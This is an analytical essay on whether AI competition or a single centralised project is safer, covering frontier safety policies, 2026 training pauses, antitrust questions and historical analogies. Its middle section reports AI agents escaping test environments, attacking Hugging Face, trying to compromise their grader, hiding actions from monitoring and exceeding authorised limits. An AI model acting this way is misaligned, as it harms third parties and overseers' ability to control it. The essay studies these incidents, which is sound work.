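The dispute gives mixed evidence on whether having several suppliers restrains a government. Anthropic rejected terms that the government wanted to apply to every supplier, and the disagreement became public. It was able to refuse partly because it had other customers, and Amodei said that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. The director of a single project under government command would have had no separate business to rely on, and might have had no right to refuse.

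But the refusal did not take the two uses away from the government. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted that the Pentagon was still free to find other contractors after the March ruling. In the earlier illustration with two suppliers, the ruler needed 75 per cent of his remaining soldiers and police to obey. If he replaced the systems that refused with the other supplier's, he would need none of them, so the refusal would restrain him only until the replacement was complete.

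A government with more suppliers can more easily replace one that refuses. If each supplier independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, a government with one supplier would be refused 80 per cent of the time. With five suppliers, all five would refuse only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). In practice, suppliers' decisions affect one another. Suppliers that see a competitor blacklisted may become more willing to agree, although a public refusal could also encourage their staff to demand the same limits.

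A replacement may also be worse. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling the company a risk, which suggests that officials did not think its models were easy to replace. A private company far ahead of all others would be better able to insist on limits. But the government would also have a stronger reason to take it over, and taking over one company would be easier than taking over several.

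The strongest restraint on the government came from a court, which protected Anthropic from punishment but could not make the Pentagon accept the company's terms. China has far more suppliers of police AI than the Pentagon has of frontier models, but those suppliers have no comparable court to turn to. Even in the United States, the two limits applied only to Anthropic's models. If Congress banned the same uses, the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by changing supplier.

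## What competing developers did about safety in 2025 and 2026

The two limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon restricted how a customer could use its models. Frontier developers also publish rules on when they will hold back their own models, and since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have made parts of those rules depend on their competitors. In 2026 both companies stopped some of their training because it had become unsafe. So far, competition seems to have weakened developers' promises more clearly than their actions, although they took most of the burdensome precautions after something had gone wrong.

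### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The original matched safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outran the safeguards. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

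Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such unconditional pledge. It lists what the company will do in three situations, mostly for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay such a model as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match the precaution but will not necessarily delay.

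None of this commits Anthropic to wait when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic argues that pausing while others carried on would achieve little, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The new policy resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which everyone's capability is public and the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

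*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains Anthropic's argument that the old pledge discouraged it from declaring a model dangerous, since the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review of some reports. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were.

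One critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong called the change massive and objected that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start. The critic has the stronger argument. A voluntary pledge restrains a company mainly because breaking it would be embarrassing, and a condition that few readers noticed made this one less embarrassing to withdraw. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

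Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made some of its safeguards conditional on what other developers do. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for a dangerous capability if another developer released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

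These conditions are stricter than "we may adjust our requirements", the summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that Fortune (2025) reported was a focus of criticism. But they would restrain OpenAI least when a competitor had been most reckless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 61 per cent and still be more protective. It might reasonably judge that this added little to the overall risk, because anyone it refused could go to the competitor. If every developer had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly more protective than the least careful developer's.

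The number of developers matters under both policies. Suppose each competitor has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 10 per cent with one competitor, 34 per cent with four and 61 per cent with nine. Any such release could trigger OpenAI's clause. It could also free Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors, which applies only if all of them are careful. Merging the American companies would remove some of these triggers, but a careless release in China could still have either effect.

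This is good evidence that competition weakens commitments, since both companies cite competitors as the reason in their own documents. It is weaker evidence that competition weakens precautions, because a company can keep strong safeguards without promising to, and the OpenAI clause only allows OpenAI to lower them.

### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies' behaviour in the summer of 2026 fits less well with a simple race to the bottom. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents when they escaped their closed test environment. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused work on its next model, Astra. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns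 by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI applied a stricter standard than before to the release of Astra. Its *Path to Astra* classes the model as the first to reach its "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the company's framework, such a model needs extra safeguards during development as well as before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required.

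A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A delay of that length matters in an industry where the best model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks.

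Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

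These decisions show that companies in close competition will sometimes give up time and sales for safety, but not how much they would give up to prevent a danger that nobody had yet seen. A developer whose agents attack another company faces investigations, lawsuits and worried customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop. Most of the harm from a far larger accident would fall on other people, and the race models suggest that developers neglect this kind of harm. The shelved release is the best evidence of restraint here, because OpenAI found the fault before the public had the model, although the company was already under close scrutiny over the summer's incidents.

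Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI decided for itself when training was safe enough to resume. Earlier in the year, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had reviewed its internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the groups had not verified the fixes.

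The July attack also shows why it helps to have outsiders who can notice a failure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face was a victim and not a competing developer, so a single project could also have outside witnesses like this. They would be less useful if the project's failures stayed inside a military network.

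### Pledges to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls on developers to slow down until safety research can catch up. He proposed that developers first give independent evaluators lasting access to their systems, much like the access employees have, and then coordinate the pace of development. As a third step, governments would cooperate internationally. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours.

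The firm promises covered much less than the endorsements. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step and that Altman said OpenAI would match it. Neither company promised to slow down. In Gan's model, inspections alone would not slow the race.

Evaluators could still make restraint easier. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence that they are careful, and Anthropic has no obvious way to get that evidence from their public statements. An evaluator with access to several companies could provide it without revealing trade secrets. Business Today also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and were working on an industry standards body. Such talks are easier among three companies than among 20, which is an argument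 for having few developers, though not necessarily only one.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. His view is consistent with caution by individual companies, but a company that rejects a common pace can take customers from those that accept it. President Trump called the safety concerns a hoax. Later that month he signed the White House accord with six companies, including Meta, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

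Competitors have copied some of one another's better ideas without any agreement to do so. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compared it with the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including closed test environments and monitoring. Documents like these let competitors and critics compare companies, and most of that benefit would disappear if there were only one project.

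### Does competition law prevent restraint?

American competition law lets a company pause development by itself, but may not let competitors agree to pause together. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, may forbid. Existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of what the companies would want to do.

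Nine days after Amodei's essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a lawsuit accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit does not prove that any agreement exists, but it may make company lawyers more cautious about what executives say to one another.

Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Amodei asked for one that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together on safety without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains how both could be right. In 2014 US regulators said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning would probably protect warnings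 about a model that escapes its test environment, but it does not settle whether competitors may agree on release dates or the speed of development.

Current and former officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies could use safety to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers with concrete concerns to a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

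Their suspicion has a sound economic basis. If all the leading developers agreed to release models later, customers would have fewer choices and might pay more, as they would under a cartel. An agreement could even reduce safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Loupia (2026) raises this type of case in connection with AI in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Developers who agreed to slow down might likewise tacitly agree not to exceed a modest standard of testing.

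The law therefore hinders technical cooperation least and a common speed limit most, although the speed limit is the measure that reduces risk most in Gan's model. The law could also push cautious developers towards centralisation, because two companies that are not allowed to agree to slow down could merge and then slow down as one, if regulators allowed the merger. A speed limit set by Congress would avoid both the cartel and the merger, but it would need political support that did not exist in September. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still presented differing views on whether joint slowing needs special protection.

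### Are the leaders more careful than the followers?

Independent comparisons can partly make up for the weakness of companies' own accounts. The best known is the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI a D each, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F each. The institute is independent of the companies, but it has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it is not neutral about what they should do.

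The leading developers at the time therefore did better on safety than most of their followers. One explanation is that a lead gives a company money and time for safety, as in the race model, where strong teams have room for precautions. If so, spreading development among many struggling companies would make it less safe.

Selection could produce the same ranking. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, so the company might have scored well whatever its market position. Talented researchers may also prefer employers with a good reputation for safety, so caution could help a company lead. Country is another confounder, because Chinese developers answer to different regulators and publish different documents. Seven companies are far too few to separate these explanations.

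Changes within a company are more informative than differences between companies. Safety policies and teams take much longer to build than a lead usually lasts, so a brief lead can hardly explain why a company is careful. Anthropic even weakened its commitment after gaining ground. It made its unconditional pledge in 2023, when it was a smaller challenger, and withdrew it in 2026, when it was one of the leaders. But its models had also become much more capable by then, so it was much closer to the point where it might have to pause. Meta provides another test because its best model had almost caught up with Google's and Anthropic's by May 2026. If leading made companies careful, Meta's safety grade should also have risen.

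Developers may also earn better grades for paperwork. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of the organisational causes of disasters, describes companies that follow risk management procedures for their own sake, without reducing the risk. A developer with a long policy and a published test result would probably score higher in an index than one with an equally good safety team and no publications.

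### How organisations come to accept risk

Organisations can become careless for reasons other than competition. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster, they come to regard the breach as normal, even if nobody is dishonest or reckless. NASA's engineers had openly recorded damage to the seals that eventually failed, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

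Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift. Pressure to deliver shifts the burden of proof, so people have to show a launch is unsafe to stop it. Past success gives false assurance. Divisions between departments keep warnings from those who could act on them, and outside inspectors grow too close to the people they inspect. Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI companies. For example, developers largely assess themselves, because the expertise needed to judge the best models comes from building them.

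Their three historical cases only partly support the claim that competition causes the problem. Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX because it was hurrying to match a new Airbus. But NASA was the only American organisation that launched astronauts, and the pressure came from its own delayed schedule. Their account of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island includes no competitor. Operators there had become used to working round small faults in a system they could not fully understand.

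A single AI project could therefore drift in the same way. It would face less pressure from domestic competitors, although a president's deadline might replace that pressure. A run of successful tests would be just as reassuring. The other two causes would probably be stronger than they are now, because the project would be secret and lack outside experts. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the power to stop a release, which the managers who want to ship it could not overrule. A single project could adopt that rule as easily as a company could, but its director might also find the rule easier to abolish.

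Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove little, because researchers resign and companies rewrite their policies both when standards slip and when organisations learn. To distinguish the two, they suggest looking at what happened before each revision. An organisation that is learning should change its rules after new information about safety, while one whose standards are slipping should loosen them after competitive events.

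The record so far fits both descriptions. OpenAI's April 2025 clause and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite loosened commitments for competitive reasons, whereas OpenAI began to rewrite its rules in August 2026 in response to a safety failure. Smaller revisions point in different directions even within one company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to approve outside reviewers. Ten weeks later it restricted its unredacted risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of the information, but the change could also keep a warning from someone who would have acted on it.

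None of these revisions can show what the same people would have done without competitors, because no country has a single frontier developer to compare them with. Barkett and colleagues propose a related comparison between the safety commitments of companies and those of governments that develop AI. Researchers could then see whether commitments erode more slowly under pressure from a ministry than under pressure from a market, but only where the government published its rules and each later change to them.

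## Historical cases used as analogies

Governments have been the only developers of dangerous technologies before, and some rulers have relied on income that took few workers to produce. The advantage of these cases over scenarios and experiments is that the outcome is known. But the outcome may have had a different cause from the one in the claim, and several of the best-known cases provide little evidence on whether the number of developers matters.

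### Oil and autocracy

A state funded by oil is the closest parallel to one that no longer needs its workers, and the "intelligence curse" is named after this comparison. Few people produce the oil, so a ruler can pay for the government without taxing everyone else. The case is mainly relevant to the claim that labour displacement leads to authoritarianism, but it also bears on centralisation because it matters who collects the money.

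*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of national income, and scored democracy from 0 to 10. It adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and each state's level of democracy five years earlier. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of its revenue goes to private owners.

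New oil also makes a country richer, which favours democracy, so the net effect depends on how poor the country was. In Ross's model, an oil field that exported $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. If AI profits had the same effect, they would do the most harm to democracy in poor states, but few poor states are likely to have any AI profits.

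Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and a comparison between countries can't adjust for all of them. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography. They found no tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many of their results suggested the opposite. Ross had already reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used only changes within countries.

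Following one country over time can also mislead, because it leaves out how similar countries changed. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 while a similar state without oil rises from 20 to 60. The oil state has gained 15 points but is now 25 points behind the other state. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) found the same pattern in Haber and Menaldo's data. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often. Oil states also became more democratic, so their own histories didn't show that they were falling behind.

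Haber and Menaldo had also averaged the years after 1980 with a much longer period when oil could hardly have mattered. No country produced a significant amount of oil per person before 1918. Until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s governments nationalised the wells or forced better contracts on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that expropriation raised governments' share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. They think this money helped autocrats withstand the spread of democracy in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they cannot prove it.

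This history fits poorly with the simple claim that centralisation leads to authoritarianism. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while a few companies dominated the world industry, and the effect appeared after control had passed to many separate governments. Whether the ruler controlled the revenue seems to have mattered more than the number of producers. A nationalised AI project would resemble a national oil company, while a country whose AI profits went to foreign shareholders would resemble an oil producer of the 1950s. The early period provides weak evidence, however, because only four countries were significant producers as late as 1949.

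Oil's effect on democracy was modest even after 1980. If the change is dated to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. Dating it to 1984 raises the estimate to 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3 per cent of the variation over time in the affected producers' scores.

Some researchers doubt that oil hinders democracy. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, studied 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008 and found no reliable long-run effect on three measures of democracy, including after 1980. But their method requires scores that change over time, so for the main measure they had to drop nine countries whose score never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If oil works by keeping autocracies unchanged,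 that analysis left out the countries where the effect was strongest.

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy on average, with large differences between regions. According to Blanco and colleagues, the link was more negative in the Middle East and North Africa and positive in Latin America. One explanation for Latin America is that oil money made rich elites less afraid that a democratic majority would tax them. AI profits could have the same effect where a government could tax those profits, which would weaken the link between job losses and repression.

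Declining oil production provides a useful check on whether oil hinders democracy, because the supposed cause weakens. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries. Ross also worked on the 2014 reply, so the two studies are not independent.

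The effect of oil wealth also depends on how democratic a country already is. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that countries were on average 8 per cent less democratic after their oil discoveries peaked than they would otherwise have been. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. AI revenue may therefore pose less risk to an established democracy than to an autocracy's chances of becoming more democratic.

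Overall, the oil evidence moderately supports the idea that rulers who do not need taxpayers are harder to replace. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a larger effect than oil, but its effect could be smaller, because software profits are easier to move abroad than an oil field and a ruler may never get hold of them.

### Irrigation and despotism

Wittfogel's *Oriental Despotism* (1957) makes a similar argument about water. He argued that large canals and dams needed so much organised labour that they concentrated power in the hands of despots, as in ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia and China. Control over computing power resembles control over a canal, where whoever guards the stretch nearest the river controls the water of every farm further down.

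Archaeologists have since shown that states existed centuries before large irrigation systems, so canals did not create them. Canals could still have made states more autocratic. This is hard to test because autocrats may be better at building canals, which would produce the same correlation. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2017) avoids this problem by using geography and climate, which no ruler could change, to work out where farming would have depended on irrigation, instead of looking at where people built canals.

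*Irrigation and Autocracy* found that countries whose farming depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic today, on a 21-point scale, than countries with rain-fed farming. Regions within countries showed a similar pattern. Ola Olsson, an economist at the University of Gothenburg, called the results compelling and surprising in ScienceNordic's *Irrigation is the source of inequality*.

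Bentzen and colleagues think the effect came through land ownership, because elites who controlled the water also acquired the land and so had more power to resist democracy later. An earlier version of the study, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), gives examples. In Lower Mesopotamia, where farms depended on river water, a small elite owned most of the land, while independent farms were common in the rain-fed north. In Punjab in the early 1920s, districts with more canal irrigation also had more land worked by tenants.

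Irrigation also made farmers easier to monitor. Egyptian officials could predict the harvest from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance, so they had less need to bargain with taxpayers. A government that used AI to estimate everyone's income might gain the same advantage, largely regardless of how many companies supplied the software.

*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) gives a more benign account of the first governments. When rivers in southern Iraq changed course and left farms dry, households that had watered their own fields needed public canals. States formed in these places, dug canals and collected tribute. Dry land offered a ruler little to seize, so the pattern suggests people accepted a government because it solved a shared problem. This is compatible with the findings of Bentzen and colleagues if later rulers used the canals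 to control people. A central AI project set up for safety could likewise be used later to control people.

Irrigation is only a loose analogy for AI. Its effect built up over many generations, and Bentzen and colleagues consider it implausible that Sweden would turn autocratic overnight if it acquired Egypt's climate. Farmers also could not copy a river, whereas anyone with enough hardware can copy an open-weight model. The case supports the general claim that control of a scarce input can strengthen an elite, but it is not evidence of how quickly that would happen with AI or whether modern courts and elections would prevent it.

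### Mass armies and nuclear weapons

In the nineteenth century, railways made it possible to move and supply much larger armies, and governments began to depend on millions of ordinary men, some of whom then got the vote. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909. Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 in 1918, and to those who had served in the war at 19. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after years of complaints that the army could draft men who were too young to vote.

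But conscription did not always bring political rights. For about 70 years Prussia combined conscription with a voting system that favoured rich taxpayers, and the Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history but no free elections. Some people also won the vote without military service, as women in New Zealand did in 1893.

The later decline of mass armies is the better comparison with AI, because precision weapons reduced rulers' need for ordinary soldiers in the late twentieth century. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and France phased out conscription around the turn of the century, and neither country took the vote away from anyone. People seem to keep rights more easily than they win them. This counts only weakly against the claim that displacement leads to authoritarianism, because both governments still needed volunteers and taxpayers, whereas AI might replace soldiers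 and taxpayers at the same time.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a technology that put enormous force under one person's control. A US president can order their use without the approval of Congress or the defence secretary, largely because a missile attack might leave only minutes to respond. Central control of such a decisive weapon has not been enough to end democracy. Elections have continued in the United States, Britain, France and India, where the state has a monopoly on these weapons. South Africa became a democracy in the early 1990s, soon after dismantling its nuclear weapons.

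The main reason is probably that nuclear weapons are useless for ruling a country. A president cannot use them to arrest opponents, read letters or break a strike, whereas AI could help with all three. Nuclear orders also pass through people. In 1974, when President Nixon was close to resigning, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no legal power to block a nuclear launch, so this safeguard depended on officers who were willing to listen to him, and automated forces would have no such officers.

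### Regulators that promote what they regulate

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme from 1947, is the usual example used to warn against letting a government project check its own safety. It built the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. In 1965 it updated its estimate of the damage a large reactor accident could do. The new estimate was higher because reactors had become larger, and the commission did not release it until 1973. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

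The commission's record is better evidence about conflicts of interest than about the number of developers. Several companies competed to build the reactors it regulated, and private utilities ran them. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator likewise belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, even though private companies operated the plants. A country with ten AI developers could have the same conflict of interest if the ministry trying to win the AI race also approved the models.

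The commission's weapons plants were much more like a single secret project, since they had no outside safety regulator. In 1949 managers at the Hanford plutonium works deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret test. Nearby residents learned of it only in 1986. Secrecy prevented the complaints and lawsuits that might have discouraged another release, though it did not cause this one.

The US Navy's reactor programme was just as centralised, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for more than three decades, held staff and suppliers to strict standards. The navy says it has never had a reactor accident. A single project can therefore invest heavily in safety. But Rickover's programme had unusual advantages. Its crews lived beside the reactors, and a serious accident could have led foreign ports to turn its ships away. The people who decide when to release an AI system would not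 bear as much of the risk, and few organisations find a leader like Rickover.

### Secrecy in the Soviet nuclear programme

The Soviet nuclear programme was a state monopoly with little outside scrutiny and a foreign rival. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works in the Urals. The authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. Until then, engineers elsewhere had no official account to learn from.

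Secrecy also made the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 more likely. Tests in 1983 had revealed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power instead. The crew's operating instructions contained no warning of this. Kroll and colleagues count Chernobyl among the disasters in which people knew of the hazard beforehand but failed to act on it for social, political or economic reasons.

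Dictatorship is a confounder, because the Soviet government hid many failures that had nothing to do with nuclear technology. In Britain, a democracy, a fire broke out in a military reactor at Windscale less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak. The British government admitted the accident almost at once and restricted sales of local milk, but it withheld the full inquiry report for 30 years. A state monopoly with military secrets gave officials in both countries a reason to conceal what had gone wrong, but Britain's press and parliament limited how much British officials could hide.

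Other countries can detect a cloud of radioactive iodine, but a failure inside a secret AI project might leave no trace that outsiders could measure. But secrecy about nuclear technology also had a safety benefit that these accidents do not show, since it made bomb designs harder to copy. Secrecy could also make dangerous AI harder to copy.

### NASA and the missing competitor

NASA had no domestic competitor when it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Kroll and colleagues describe how some people among the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk from Challenger's seals, but the organisation did not put their knowledge together. Barkett and colleagues trace a drift in standards before Challenger. Standards drifted again before Columbia, after foam had often broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle without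 causing a disaster.

Managers and engineers at NASA disagreed widely about the shuttle's risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the Challenger disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Over the 135 flights the shuttle eventually made, the chance of losing at least one would be about 0.1 per cent on the managers' figure and 74 per cent on the engineers'.

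A second supplier can make it easier to reject a product that seems unsafe. In 2024 NASA decided that Boeing's Starliner capsule was too risky to bring home the two astronauts it had carried to the International Space Station. They returned the following year in a capsule built by SpaceX. An army that depended on a single AI project would have no other supplier to turn to if it began to doubt the project's models.

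In the 1960s, however, the race between the United States and the Soviet Union to reach the Moon first put crews in danger, even though each country's space programme was a national monopoly. In 1967 three American astronauts died when their Apollo capsule caught fire during a ground test, and a Soviet cosmonaut died three months later when his Soyuz capsule crashed.

The space programme differs from AI because its failures kill a few volunteers in public view. This may make it a favourable case for a single project, since NASA faced a full investigation after each failure. But the investigation after Challenger did not prevent the loss of Columbia. Separate regulators do not fully solve the problem either, because they depend on what developers tell them. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing assured regulators that a new subsystem of its 737 MAX was already proven in a military tanker.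 The two aircraft differed in ways that pilots never heard about, and fatal crashes followed.

### Competition between banks

Banking provides far more data on competition and risk than nuclear power or spaceflight, because many countries have changed how freely their banks can compete. One theory, which matches the race models, is that competition encourages banks to take risks by reducing the future profits they stand to lose. Suppose a gamble would earn a bank's owners an extra $20 million if it succeeded but has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the bank. The expected gain is $18 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $300 million, the expected loss is $30 million and the owners refuse. Once competition has cut those profits to $100 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and they accept.

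Another theory predicts the opposite. Banks with little competition charge higher interest, so their borrowers have to take more risks to repay their loans, and more of them default. A country may also be unable to let its biggest banks fail. Their managers know this and can gamble, expecting taxpayers to cover the losses.

The data do not clearly favour either theory. Zigraiova and Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability, even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. The results depended partly on how researchers defined competition and stability.

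Two countries with concentrated banking show how an average of nearly zero can hide large differences. Canada's few big banks all survived the 2008 financial crisis, while Iceland's three largest, which made up most of its banking system, collapsed within days of one another. Rules and supervision probably mattered more than the number of banks, much as Forethought expects the design of an AI project to matter more than whether there is only one.

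The banking estimates are the best evidence against treating the race models as a general law, because they come from real companies with money at stake. But they do not transfer easily to AI. Most of them compare moderate differences in competition among many banks, whereas in Gan's model the largest gain comes from going from two developers to one. Bank owners also lose much of their investment if their own bank fails, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it, and central bank lending could not contain the damage.

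### AT&T's telephone operators

The American telephone company AT&T had a near-monopoly and was slow to automate. In the early twentieth century its operators connected calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young women in the United States. An automatic exchange opened in Indiana in 1892, and independent telephone companies adopted the technology before AT&T did. AT&T began converting its own exchanges only in 1919. By 1940 more than half of the network was automated, but the last manual exchange did not close until 1978.

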